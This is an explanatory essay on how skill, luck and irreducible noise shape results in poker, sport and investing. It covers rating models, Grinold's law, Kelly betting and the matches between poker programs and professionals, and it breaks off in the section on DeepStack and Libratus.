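# Skill and luck in poker, sport and financial markets, and what noise leaves for superior intelligence to gain

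## What skill, luck and noise mean in a contest

Skill and luck both help decide who wins most contests, but their shares differ greatly. A world chess champion beats an amateur in almost every game. A top poker professional also has an advantage over an amateur, but may still lose over an evening of play. Team sport and investing are like poker in that the better team or investor comes out ahead on average, but single results vary widely around that average.

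Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015), in *Beyond Chance?*, ranked players on a large online poker site by their results over six months and selected the best 1% and the worst 1%. They then drew random samples from the hands each group played in the following six months, where a hand is one round of the game, from the shuffle to the award of the money. In samples of 100 hands, the players who had ranked best trailed those who had ranked worst 43% of the time. This fell to 29% with 1,000 hands and 4% with 10,000. These figures imply that over an evening at one table, or roughly 300 hands, the stronger player trails about 38% of the time. The two groups mostly faced other opponents, so a direct match between them would probably show the difference in skill in fewer hands.

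No predictor, however intelligent, could remove all the uncertainty in such results with the information available. The uncertainty that remains is irreducible noise. If it limits what the best human player can win, does it also limit what a superhuman AI could win?

### The skill–luck continuum

Michael Mauboussin, an investment strategist who also teaches at Columbia Business School, arranged activities on a line from luck to skill in his book *The Success Equation* (2012). Roulette and lotteries, which luck decides entirely, are at one end, and running and swimming races are at the other, with chess and checkers beside them. Most activities fall in between. According to FutureBlind's *How to separate luck and skill*, a reader's notes on the book, Mauboussin puts poker, investing and business strategy towards the luck end, without denying that they all involve skill. Sports fall at different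 points along the line. According to CFA Institute's *Book Review* (2013), basketball is mainly a matter of skill, while hockey has a large component of luck.

The line is mainly useful for deciding how many results to collect before judging anyone. A single footrace is good evidence of who is faster, but judging who plays poker better takes far more than one evening.

Mauboussin uses a dictionary definition of skill as the ability to apply what one knows readily when performing. He found luck harder to define, and in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton he set three conditions for it: it happens to a particular person or organisation, it can be good or bad, and a different outcome could reasonably have occurred. On this account nobody makes their own luck, because anything a person can do to improve the odds counts as skill. Slightly different definitions work better for measurement. Skill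 is whatever a competitor brings to a contest that raises its expected result and persists from one trial to the next. Luck is the part of a result that skill does not explain and that does not persist.

Mauboussin recommends testing whether an activity involves any skill by asking whether one can lose on purpose. The professional poker player Annie Duke used the same test five years before his book, in written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, *Annie Duke's Testimony to Congress* (2007). She represented a players' association that wanted poker exempt from a law against online gambling. She argued that a golfer or a tennis player can throw a match, but someone who keeps playing roulette, slot machines or the lottery cannot deliberately lose or win. A poker player can easily lose on purpose by folding every good hand and calling with every bad one.

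The test separates activities that involve no skill from all the others, but it cannot measure how much skill an activity involves, since hold'em and chess both pass. It also gives an odd result for the stock market. Trading fees aside, picking shares that will do worse than the rest is as hard as picking winners, because anyone who could reliably identify the losers could profit by betting against them. How hard either task is depends on how efficient the market is.

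Regression to the mean gives a better measure. When a result owes much to luck, an extreme performance tends to have a more ordinary one after it, because the luck does not repeat. FutureBlind's notes give Mauboussin's formula for the best estimate of a competitor's true level:

estimated true average = group average + *c* × (observed average − group average)

The factor *c* runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a team has won 70% of its games in a league where the average is 50%. If results were all skill, *c* would be 1 and the best forecast for next season would be 70% again. If they were all luck, *c* would be 0 and the forecast would be 50%. With *c* at 0.6, the forecast is 62%. The correlation between one period's results and the next usually serves as the estimate of *c*, so a high correlation means little regression toward the average and suggests skill.

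The inference can fail in both directions. A team that sells its best players will fall back towards the average with no change in its luck, and a rich club may stay on top for reasons that have little to do with its coach. FutureBlind also records Mauboussin's warning that in many fields the correlations are unstable, so past correlations are a poor guide.

### How a hand of Texas hold'em works

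No-limit Texas hold'em is the most popular form of poker, and most research on skill in poker concerns it. Before each hand, two players put in forced bets, the small blind and the big blind, so there is always money to win. Every player then receives two private cards, and the first round of betting begins. A player can fold, giving up the hand and any money already in it, call by matching the current bet, or raise by increasing it. "No-limit" means that a raise can be as large as all the chips in front of the player.

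The dealer next turns three shared cards face up (the flop), then a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with a round of betting after each. If more than one player remains at the end, they show their cards, and the player who can make the best five-card hand from their two private cards and the five shared ones wins the pot. Many hands end before this because all players but one have folded. The last player then wins without showing any cards, which is why a bluff can succeed.

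Researchers count winnings in big blinds to compare games at different stakes. A player who has won $20 in 400 hands with a $2 big blind has won 10 big blinds, or 2.5 per 100 hands. Researchers who study poker programs often use thousandths of a big blind per hand, written mbb/game. In that unit, the same player's rate is 25 mbb/game.

### Four sources of uncertainty

The everyday word "luck" covers several things, and they respond very differently to a better player.

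Random events are the clearest case. In hold'em these are the deal and the order of the shared cards. The shuffle has already fixed that order, so the next card is hidden rather than undecided, but no player can fairly learn what it is, and the card itself gives no clues. One line of research measures chance in a game by comparing ordinary players' winnings with those of an imagined player who knows exactly which cards will come. This method suits only simple games. Potter van Loon and colleagues point out that no-limit hold'em has far too many possible situations for anyone to apply it accurately.

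Hidden information differs from this because someone at the table already has it. The opponent knows the two private cards and bets accordingly, so the betting gives evidence about them. A good player uses that evidence to narrow the possibilities, and a good opponent makes this harder by playing some weak hands like strong ones. In chess, both players see the whole board. According to Duke, this was why John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory, modelled decision-making on poker rather than chess, which he regarded as mere calculation. Skill can therefore remove some of the uncertainty about an opponent's hand, and how much depends on how well the opponent conceals it.

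When competitors are closely matched, results are hard to predict even if nothing in the game is random or hidden. Two equally strong chess grandmasters, for example, have equal chances against each other. Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, separate this effect from luck in their statistical model of contests. They define luck as the chance of beating an infinitely good opponent. In chess that chance may be zero, in roulette it is one half, and poker and backgammon lie between. Their model accounts separately for the typical gap in strength between two competitors, which depends on who is competing as well as on the game. A tournament open only to international masters shows few distinct levels of play, though chess as a whole has many.

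Regression to the mean cannot distinguish a game of chance from a game of skill between evenly matched players. In a league of identical chess players, last year's champion would on average finish in the middle of the table this year, as if the game were roulette. Mauboussin's claim that luck matters more as skill rises is about fields whose players become more evenly matched in this way. If a much stronger player joined, the advantage would show immediately in chess, but in poker it would take many hands to show because of the luck of the cards.

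The remaining source is ignorance that more data or more thought could remove. Suppose a hold'em player has four cards of one suit after the flop and needs a fifth. Nine of the 47 unseen cards belong to that suit, and the chance that at least one of them arrives in the next two cards is about 35%. A beginner who does not know this figure is uncertain about both the odds and the cards to come, and arithmetic can remove only the uncertainty about the odds. In chess, all uncertainty about a position is removable in principle, because the position determines the result of perfect play by both sides, even when no human or machine can work it out.

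Of these four, only random events are entirely irreducible noise. Hidden information adds to that noise only insofar as nobody can infer it, and closeness and ignorance add nothing. Poker is convenient to study because its rules specify exactly what is random and what is hidden, which nothing does for sport or markets. Before a football match, a bettor may not know how the ball will bounce, which players have injuries the club has kept quiet, or how strong the teams are. A share price likewise depends on news that does not exist yet, accounts the company has not published, and published figures nobody has studied properly. These kinds of uncertainty are very different, but they look the same in the record of results.

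### Edge, standard deviation and standard error

A biased coin shows how skill and noise combine over many trials. Suppose a coin lands heads 51% of the time and a gambler bets one dollar on heads at each toss, at even odds. The gambler wins a dollar with probability 0.51 and loses one with probability 0.49, so the edge, or expected gain per trial, is 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 dollars, which is two cents.

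Each toss wins or loses a dollar, so the standard deviation, the typical distance of a single result from the average, is almost exactly one dollar. This noise is fifty times the two-cent edge. Over many tosses, the edge adds up in proportion to their number, but the noise grows only with the square root of that number, because good and bad tosses partly cancel. The standard error, the typical error of a measured average, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of tosses.

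| Tosses | Expected total gain | Standard deviation of the total | Standard error of the average | Chance of being behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.02 | $1 | $1.00 | 49% |
| 100 | $2 | $10 | $0.10 | 38% |
| 2,500 | $50 | $50 | $0.02 | 15% |
| 10,000 | $200 | $100 | $0.01 | 2% |

The standard error takes 2,500 tosses to shrink to the size of the edge, and about one gambler in seven is still losing at that point. If the coin lands heads 55% of the time, the edge is ten cents, five times as large. The noise in each toss is almost the same, so the standard error shrinks to the size of this larger edge after about 100 tosses, 25 times sooner.

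Online poker is close to the 51% coin. In the samples that Potter van Loon and colleagues drew, the best 1% of players out-earned the worst 1% by 21.2 big blinds per 100 hands, or about 0.2 per hand. The rates at which the best players fell behind the worst imply a standard deviation of about 12 big blinds per hand for the difference in winnings between one player from each group. The noise in a hand is thus nearly sixty times the gap in skill, even between players from opposite ends of the ranking.

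For the same reason, a win rate means little without the number of hands behind it. Potter van Loon and colleagues compare a player who has won 500 big blinds in 1,000 hands with one who has won 40,000 in 100,000. Few people would call the first player better, despite the higher rate of 50 big blinds per 100 hands against 40. The researchers therefore divide each player's win rate by its standard error. If both players' results vary equally from hand to hand, the second player's score is eight times the first's.

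## What the mathematics says about noise and the value of skill

In the coin-tossing example, noise hides an edge for a while but does not reduce it. In other settings, noise can stop even a perfect player from winning every game, or limit how fast a bettor's money grows, however well the bettor predicts. Anyone who treats these effects as the same will misjudge what a much better player could achieve.

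### The chance of winning one game

Statisticians often describe two-player contests with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every player one number for strength. The chance that one player beats another depends only on *s*, the difference between their numbers:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

When the players are equal, *s* is 0 and each wins half the games. The better player wins 73% of games at a difference of 1, 88% at 2 and more than 99% at 5. Coyette, Modera and colleagues (2026), in *On rankings in multiplayer games*, also write the model as a ratio, so that a player with a strength of three beats one with a strength of one in three games out of four. As Jerdee and Newman recount, Bradley and Terry described the model in 1952 without knowing that Zermelo had introduced it in 1929. Elo ratings, which rank chess players, are essentially a version of the model that is updated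 after every game.

In this model a strong enough player wins practically every game, which cannot be right for backgammon or for a hand of poker. Jerdee and Newman therefore treat each game as a mixture. With probability α a coin toss decides the winner, and otherwise skill decides as before. The formula becomes

chance of winning = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^(−β*s*))

Roulette has an α of 1, and chess should have an α of 0. As *s* grows, the chance of winning approaches 1 − α/2. If a coin toss decides one game in five (α = 0.2), an infinitely skilled player loses half of those games and so wins 90% overall.

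The other new quantity, β, is the depth of competition. Jerdee and Newman define a "level" as a gap in strength at which the better player wins 73% of games, leaving luck aside, and β is the number of levels between two typical competitors. The backgammon champion William Robertie used almost the same unit in 1980, but he counted the steps from the worst player to the best. That count tends to rise as more players join, a problem β avoids.

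Jerdee and Newman fitted the formula to six collections of results from sports and games, each with 1,951 to 29,397 matches, and to nine social hierarchies, most of them among animals. The table gives their estimates for the sports and games and, for contrast, for captive mice, where a win means one mouse dominates another. The last two columns follow from the formula.

| Contest | Depth β | Luck α | Wins by the better of two typical competitors | Wins by an infinitely skilled competitor |
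|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrabble tournaments | 0.68 | 0.09 | 65% | 95.5% |
| NBA basketball | 1.01 | 0.13 | 70% | 93.5% |
| Online chess | 1.17 | 0.07 | 74% | 96.5% |
| Men's professional tennis | 1.44 | 0.04 | 80% | 98% |
| Men's international football | 1.73 | 0.04 | 84% | 98% |
| Super Smash Bros. Melee (video game) | 1.77 | 0.07 | 83% | 96.5% |
| Captive mice | 26.48 | 0.25 | 87.5% | 87.5% |

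All six sports and games are shallow, with fewer than two levels between typical competitors. Jerdee and Newman suspect that players and spectators prefer contests between near equals because mismatches are dull.

Jerdee and Newman's estimates of α for the sports and games are weak evidence of luck. Their estimate for chess is 0.07, although chess contains no random device. Since α cannot be negative, any uncertainty about it pulls the average estimate above zero, and for most of these contests they could not rule out a true value of zero. They also hid a random fifth of the results, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the hidden games, repeating this at least 50 times for each collection. For many of the sports and games, a version of the model without luck predicted the results about as well.

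The difficulty is that high luck and low depth produce similar records. Compare two imaginary games, one with no luck and another in which a coin toss decides two games in five:

| Difference in skill *s* | Better player wins if α = 0 and β = 1 | Better player wins if α = 0.4 and β = 2.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 64% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 5 | 99% | 80% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% |

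It would take a very long record to tell the two games apart at differences of up to 1. They separate clearly only at differences of 2 or more, and under Jerdee and Newman's assumptions only about one pair in twenty differs by that much. The same confusion appears in real data. When Jerdee and Newman set α to zero for the mice, the estimated depth fell from 26 to 2.1, close to that of a sport.

Upsets between near equals therefore do not show that a far stronger player would also suffer them. In the chess sample, the better of two typical players won about three games in four, but this does not mean that the best chess program must lose a quarter of its games to amateurs. The rules of chess contain no element of chance that would force such losses. We cannot work out from the rules of basketball or football how often a far stronger team could win, and only results from severe mismatches could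 show this.

These estimates need some care because Jerdee and Newman left out draws, which made up 10 to 30% of the matches in chess and football. A weak football team's draw with a strong one therefore does not count as an upset. The model also puts no upper limit on skill, although nobody can do better than perfect play in a real game.

The shape of the curve is uncertain too. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight sets of results, including chess, Go, tennis and Scrabble. In that model, the probability that one player beats another depends only on the difference between their ratings. For most of the sets, they estimated ratings from one part of the data, then checked whether using the two ratings separately predicted the rest better than the difference alone. They rejected the model in all eight sets. Simple Elo-type ratings still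 predicted the next game better than more flexible systems in six of them, largely because most players had played too few games for a flexible system to learn from. The model is therefore a reasonable guide to games like those already on record, but a poor basis for estimating how often a player far stronger than any on record would win.

Ratings can also understate great skill when a game depends heavily on luck. In the imaginary game with an α of 0.4, an infinitely skilled player wins 80% of games, so a Bradley–Terry rating fitted to that record would put the player only 1.4 above the opposition. *Adapting Skill Ratings to Luck-Based Hidden-Information Games* (2025) describes the standard rating systems as less accurate in such games.

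### Many games

A ceiling on one game matters much less over a series. A player who wins 80% of single games wins a best-of-seven match 97% of the time. The arithmetic of the coin applies to any long series. By this square-root law, after *n* independent trials

chance of being ahead ≈ Φ(edge × √*n* / standard deviation)

Here Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations from its centre. It is 50% at zero, 84% at one and about 98% at two. A player who wants a 98% chance of being ahead therefore needs

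*n* = (2 × standard deviation / edge)²

For the 51% coin this gives the 10,000 tosses of the earlier table, and halving the edge always quadruples the number.

For this reason, Potter van Loon and colleagues argue, whether skill outweighs chance in poker depends on how many hands count as the game. Small samples also distort rankings. When Coyette and colleagues ranked 17 members of their own group using 300 games of whist, those who had played few games tended to rank near the top or bottom. Two of the three players with fewer than twenty games took the bottom two places under every ranking method.

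The approximation assumes independent trials, a constant edge and no single trial that dominates the total. A trading strategy that makes small gains for years and then loses everything in a day violates the last condition, but its record looks excellent until that day.

### Grinold's law and correlated bets

Richard Grinold, who later ran research at Barclays Global Investors, published the same relation for fund managers in 1989 as the "fundamental law of active management". Menchero (2017), in *Rethinking the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, states it as

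information ratio = information coefficient × √breadth

The information ratio is the return a manager earns above a benchmark, such as a share index, divided by the standard deviation of that extra return. The information coefficient measures skill as the correlation between the manager's forecasts and what happens. Breadth is the number of independent bets the manager makes in a given period.

The coin example shows why this is the square-root law again. If a manager is right 51% of the time about events with even odds, the correlation between calls and outcomes is 0.02, which is almost exactly the edge divided by the standard deviation. With 2,500 independent calls a year, the information ratio is 0.02 × 50 = 1, and the manager beats the benchmark in about 84% of years. With 100 calls a year, the ratio is 0.2, and the manager beats the benchmark in about 58% of years. With only four calls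 a year, the manager would have to be right about 72% of the time to reach a ratio of 1. Consilient Observer's *Dispersion and Alpha Conversion* (2020) summarises the law as skill times opportunity.

Real bets are rarely independent, because shares tend to rise and fall together. Suppose the results of every pair of bets have a correlation of only 0.01. Adding more bets does not cancel the noise they share, so even an unlimited number is worth no more than 100 independent ones. With an information coefficient of 0.02, the information ratio then stays below 0.2.

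In Menchero's example, spreading money over 2,500 uncorrelated shares would multiply the manager's skill by 50. Menchero then adds one common factor that drives both the risk and the expected returns, with a volatility equal to 5% of each share's own. The multiplier drops below 20, which is what fewer than 400 independent bets would give. Correlation can also help, since two profitable bets that tend to lose at different times are worth more than two independent ones.

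Menchero also reports a formula by Ding and Martin for forecasts whose accuracy varies from period to period. Under this formula, the information ratio cannot exceed the average information coefficient divided by that coefficient's standard deviation, however many assets the manager trades. A forecaster who is good on average but erratic therefore gains little from trading ever more shares at once. *Active Risk and Information Ratio* recommends the same quotient over Grinold's formula as a more consistent estimate of the information ratio. The combined ratio still grows over the years if errors in different years are independent, so an information ratio of 0.2 a year becomes 1 over 25 years.

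In practice the law often overstates what managers can achieve. Many managers treat every share they hold as a separate bet, which Menchero says typically makes the expected ratio too high. Rules such as a ban on betting against shares also stop managers from acting fully on their forecasts. Michaud, Esch and Michaud, in *Estimation Error and the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, object that popular applications of the law leave out errors in the estimates it uses. They used simulations to argue that adding shares or trading more often to raise breadth is often unreliable and can be self-defeating.

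### Information and the growth of capital

So far the size of each bet has been fixed. A bettor who reinvests the winnings cares about how fast capital grows, and that rate has an exact limit. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler with a private wire that brings the results of baseball games between two equal teams before they become public, while bets are still taken at even money. If the wire is always right, the gambler bets everything on each game and doubles the money every time.

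Now suppose that the wire is right with probability *q* and the gambler stakes a fraction *f* of the capital on each game. After *W* wins and *L* losses,

capital = starting capital × (1 + *f*)^*W* × (1 − *f*)^*L*

Taking logarithms to base 2 turns this product into a sum. Over a long series the share of wins settles at *q*, so the capital grows at a rate of

*G* = *q* log₂(1 + *f*) + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *f*)

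doublings per bet. This is highest where *q*/(1 + *f*) = (1 − *q*)/(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 2*q* − 1. The best stake, as a fraction of capital, equals the edge per dollar. Putting it back into the formula gives the best possible growth rate:

*G*max = 1 + *q* log₂ *q* + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)

For this bet, *G*max exactly equals the mutual information between the signal and the outcome, which is the average amount by which the signal reduces uncertainty about the outcome. Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy, the average number of yes-or-no answers, or bits, needed to determine the outcome under the best scheme. The result of an even contest has an entropy of 1 bit. After a message from the wire, some uncertainty remains unless the wire is perfect.

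| Chance of being right | Best stake | Best growth, bits per bet | Bets needed to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2% | 0.00029 | about 3,470 |
| 55% | 10% | 0.0072 | 138 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.029 | 34 |
| 75% | 50% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |

For small edges, the growth rate of capital rises with the square of the edge. Raising the chance of winning from 55% to 60% doubles the edge and makes capital grow four times as fast. The square-root law follows the same pattern, so the number of bets needed to double the money is always about 1.4 times the number needed for the standard error to shrink to the size of the edge.

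If noise limits accuracy to 60% on every such bet, no intelligence can make capital grow by more than 0.029 bits per bet. A forecaster who knows which forecasts to trust can gain far more if 60% is only the average. For example, a bettor who is certain about one bet in five and can only guess at the others is also right 60% of the time on average, but can stake everything when certain and nothing otherwise. Capital then grows by 0.2 bits per bet, nearly seven times as much.

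The limit also holds with more than two outcomes. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of outcome *x* before the signal, and *p*(*x*|*y*) its probability after signal *y*. At fair odds, a dollar on *x* returns 1/*p*(*x*) dollars if *x* happens. The bettor divides all the capital among the outcomes, with a share *b*(*x*|*y*) on *x*. This does not force anyone to gamble, because stakes in proportion to the fair odds return the same money whatever happens. If *x* occurs, the capital grows by a factor of *b*(*x*|*y*)/*p*(*x*), and the growth rate is the average logarithm of that factor. Multiplying and dividing inside the logarithm by *p*(*x*|*y*) gives

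*G* = average of log₂[*p*(*x*|*y*)/*p*(*x*)] − average of log₂[*p*(*x*|*y*)/*b*(*x*|*y*)]

The average before the minus sign is the mutual information. The average after it measures how far the bettor's stakes differ from the true probabilities. It is never negative, and is zero only when the stakes match those probabilities. *The Bayesian Origins of Growth Rates in Stochastic Environments* (2022) derives the growth rate in this form, and *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) uses the same penalty for wrong stakes to prove that no betting strategy can gain more from a signal than the mutual information.

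This equation separates noise from poor judgement. Better judgement can at most reduce the penalty to zero. After that, a bettor can grow richer faster only by finding better signals, and irreducible noise limits how good those signals can be.

*Information Propagation Across Investor Types* (2026) applies Kelly's limit to next-day returns in the Korean share market. It adds Fano's inequality, which limits how often any algorithm can predict correctly from a given signal. If a share is equally likely to rise or fall, no algorithm can predict the direction with more than 60% accuracy from a signal that carries 0.029 bits about it. Even the best portfolio may fall short of the limit on growth, which is the mutual information between signal and return, because an investor, unlike Kelly's gambler, usually cannot bet separately on each possible return.

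Assuming fair odds also leaves out other people's mistakes, which are an important source of profit. Kelly showed that, if the bookmaker takes no margin, any departure from fair odds raises the best growth rate. An even-money offer on an event with a true chance of 60% is worth 0.029 bits to someone who knows that chance, even without a private wire. A signal adds its mutual information to that. Kelly expected such offers to shrink, because bettors would back an outcome with generous odds until the odds fell. He thought stock market speculation probably worked the same way.

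A bookmaker's margin sharply reduces the rate at which a skilled bettor's money can grow. If the bookmaker asks for $110 to win $100 on an even contest, a bettor has to be right 52.4% of the time to break even, so at 52% the best choice is not to bet. At 55%, the margin cuts the best growth rate from 0.0072 to 0.0020 bits per bet, and doubling the money takes about 500 bets instead of 138.

### Ruin from stakes that are too large

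A bettor with a real edge can still go broke. Staking everything on each bet gives the highest average capital, but that average comes entirely from the unlikely case in which every bet wins. At 60% accuracy, ten such even-money bets multiply the average capital by 6.2, yet the bettor has only a 1 in 165 chance of ending with 1,024 times the starting sum and otherwise ends with nothing. Kelly points out that a gambler who continues in this way goes broke with probability one.

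Smaller overbets also reduce growth. For a bettor who is right 60% of the time, capital grows fastest with a stake of 20% of capital on each bet. A 10% stake still gives three-quarters of that growth rate. Growth falls to zero at a stake of about 39%, and with a 60% stake, capital halves roughly every eight bets in the long run, even though each bet has a positive expected gain.

Overconfidence leads to the same result. A bettor who is right 60% of the time but believes it is 70% will stake 40% of their capital. The wrong stake reduces growth by 0.033 bits per bet, more than the 0.029 bits the signal adds, so the capital slowly shrinks. By contrast, as *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018) notes, a bettor who follows Kelly's rule can lose any single race but never goes bust. This holds only if the bettor's probabilities are right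 and the money is infinitely divisible.

At 60% accuracy and the best stake, capital growing at its long-run rate would double in about 34 bets, but after that many bets there is still about one chance in four that it is below where it started. Kelly claims that in an endless game his rule eventually overtakes any other fixed way of dividing the money and stays ahead. If the game ends after a set number of bets, he accepts that the best stake depends on how the gambler weighs a fortune against the risk of going broke. His result also requires that the bettor can reinvest the profits and that the odds stay the same as the stakes grow, which would not hold for a very large bettor.

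### A cap on one result, a cap on the edge, and a delay

Of these limits, a cap on one result, such as 1 − α/2, is the least restrictive, because a long series largely overcomes it. It also doesn't limit winnings where the amounts vary. A trader who is right on only half of trades can have a large edge if the gains are bigger than the losses.

A cap on the edge is more serious, because repeating the bet does not raise it. If the available information supports at most 60% accuracy on an even-money bet, the highest expected profit is 20 cents per dollar staked. How much this matters depends on the headroom, the gap between the best present performance and the best possible. If the best current bettors are right 59% of the time, a superhuman predictor could add very little on that bet. If they are right 52% of the time, reaching 60% would make capital grow about 25 times as fast. To make it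 grow faster still, the predictor would need better information, more independent bets or opponents who set the odds less accurately.

A skilled bettor's edge applies in full starting with the first bet, even though it takes much longer for the results to confirm that edge.

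## Poker programs against professional players

Four programs have played professionals at no-limit hold'em in matches that their developers documented in detail. Claudico lost in 2015, DeepStack won in 2016, Libratus won in 2017, and Pluribus won in two experiments published in 2019. The first three played heads-up (against one opponent at a time), while Pluribus played at tables of six. The developers needed tens of thousands of hands, or a way of removing luck from the score, to show that the winning programs were better.

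### How the programs find a strategy

The heads-up programs try to approximate a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to pick each option at random with equal probability. In any two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, as long as the players take turns in each position. A strategy's exploitability is how much it loses on average to the best counter-strategy, so an exact equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

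Programs find such strategies by playing against themselves. The standard method is counterfactual regret minimization, which the developers of Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm, explain in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*. The program starts by playing at random. After each practice hand it goes back over its decisions and works out what every other option would have won, which it can do because it knows the strategies on all sides. It then adds to a running total for each option:

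regret for option *a* = sum over practice hands of (value of *a* − average value of the program's mix of options at the time)

In the simplest version, the program then chooses among the options with positive regret, in proportion to that regret. Suppose that in the first practice hand folding, calling and raising are worth −1, 2 and 5 big blinds. Choosing at random is worth 2 on average, so the regrets are −3, 0 and 3, and the program will raise next time. Once its simulated opponent, which is also learning, folds weak hands to these raises and calls with strong ones, raising earns less. The regret for raising then falls, and the program can choose other options again. In two-player games of this kind, the average of all the strategies used during practice approaches a Nash equilibrium.

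*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) reports that this family of methods essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em in 2015, using more than 900 years of processor time. Every bet in that game has a fixed size, and there are about 10^14 decision points. Heads-up no-limit hold'em can have more than 10^160, so programs for it first solve a smaller version that treats similar hands as identical and allows only a few bet sizes. Brown and Sandholm call the resulting rough plan a blueprint.

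During a match, the programs improve on the rough plan by searching for a better strategy for the current situation. This is harder than in chess, because the value of a bet depends on what the player would have done with other cards. If a player makes large bets only with the best possible hand, opponents will learn to fold. Pluribus therefore calculates how it would play every hand it could be holding before acting on the one it has.

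The programs differ mainly in when they search and how far ahead they look. Claudico searched only in the last round of betting. Libratus usually began in the third round and solved the rest of the hand. DeepStack searches before every decision, with a neural network to estimate what the later rounds are worth. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, proved that if the network's errors are smaller than ε and each search runs *T* rounds of regret minimization, then

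exploitability < *k*₁ε + *k*₂/√*T*

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants that depend on the game. To play at human speed, however, DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes, and the proof does not cover this shortcut.

At a six-player table, even an exact equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which several players each choose a point on a ring and try to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many, and if each player chooses a point from a different one, they will not end up evenly spaced. Pluribus uses the same methods as the heads-up programs but lacks their guarantee, so the evidence for its strength is purely experimental. Computing its blueprint took eight days on one server, which Brown and Sandholm price at about $144.

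### Claudico and duplicate hands

Claudico played four of the best heads-up specialists, Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les, at a Pittsburgh casino in April and May 2015. Each played 20,000 hands, 80,000 in total. The four shared $100,000. Each received at least $10,000, and the rest depended on how far each finished ahead of the worst performer.

The organisers reduced luck by dealing every hand twice, with the human's and the program's cards swapped. Ganzfried (2015), who helped build Claudico, gives an example in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*. One human holds two aces against the program's two kings and wins $5,000. In another room, a second human has the kings against the program's aces and loses $10,000. The program is $5,000 ahead over the two hands, so it has played them better.

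The professionals won by 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands, or about 92 mbb/game. This was significant at the 90% but not the 95% level, which implies a standard error of roughly 47 to 56 mbb/game if the test was two-sided. Poker players regard a margin of this size as large, but 80,000 hands still left some doubt about it, even with duplicate hands.

The professionals also found a weakness in how Claudico handled bet sizes it had not prepared for. It treated each such bet as the nearest size in its stored strategy, so its estimate of the pot could be badly wrong. In one hand it folded an ace and a four after putting in almost 10,000 of its 20,000 chips. It needed to win only about a quarter of the time to justify calling, and against the opponent's actual cards it would have won about a third. The strategy it looked up was for a hand in which it had put in only about 7,000.

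### Removing luck from the score

Duplicate hands cancel only part of the luck. AIVAT, a scoring method that researchers developed for poker programs, removes much more of it by correcting the result for every random event whose probabilities they know. For a card, the correction is

adjusted result = actual result − (estimated value after the card − average estimated value over all possible cards)

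Suppose a card that helps the program arrives 20% of the time. The program wins 11 big blinds if the card arrives and loses 1 if it does not, so it wins 1.4 on average. Before the match, the researchers estimated that the hand would be worth 10 big blinds with the card and nothing without it, or 2 on average. If the card arrives, they subtract 8 from the result and score the hand as 3. If it does not, they add 2 and score the hand as 1. The average is still 1.4, but the standard deviation falls from 4.8 big blinds to 0.8.

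The average is still correct when the estimates are inaccurate, though poor estimates leave more noise. If the researchers had valued the hand with the card at 5 big blinds instead of 10, the scores would have been 7 and 0, which again average 1.4.

AIVAT applies the same correction to the program's own random choices, such as whether to bluff. It also averages over all the hands the program could have held, because its opponents could not see its cards and would have acted the same way against any of those hands. It cannot correct for the humans' choices, since nobody knows the probabilities behind them.

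*AIVAT* (2016) reported that the method cut the standard deviation by two thirds, so that researchers needed about a tenth as many hands. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) found almost the same reduction, 68%, in a million hands that a small program played against itself. With DeepStack's more accurate estimates of hand values, the reduction was 85%.

This correction is safe only if researchers choose their estimates before they see the results. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) used the published hands from one Pluribus experiment to fit the estimates to the results. This made Pluribus and all 13 humans appear to win more than 2,000 mbb/game, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. With other estimates, they could make any chosen player appear to have won, or lost, with overwhelming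 statistical significance. They know of no published match in which anyone chose the estimates this way, and they consider the original Pluribus results correct.

### DeepStack and Libratus

DeepStack's developers recruited 33 professionals from 17 countries through the International Federation of Poker and asked each to play 3,000 hands over four weeks in late 2016. The top three finishers won 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars. Only 11 players completed all 3,000 hands, and the 33 together played 44,852.

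DeepStack won 492 mbb/game in the raw results and 486 after the AIVAT correction, which narrowed the 95% interval from ±220 to ±40. These intervals imply a standard deviation of about 24 big blinds per hand before the correction and a little over 4 after it.

The correction made much more difference for individual players. Dmitry Lesnoy finished his 3,000 hands ahead by 87 mbb/game, but AIVAT estimated that DeepStack had outplayed him by 411. Martin Sturc won 515 mbb/game in actual chips, but his AIVAT score, the best of any finisher, was a loss of 70 with an interval of ±119. He was the only finisher whom DeepStack did not beat by a statistically significant margin.

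The margin of 486 probably overstates DeepStack's advantage over the best humans. Few players were likely to win a prize, so many had little reason to concentrate or finish. Those who finished lost by an average of 394. Brown and Sandholm, who built a rival program, also point out that DeepStack's opponents were not heads-up specialists.

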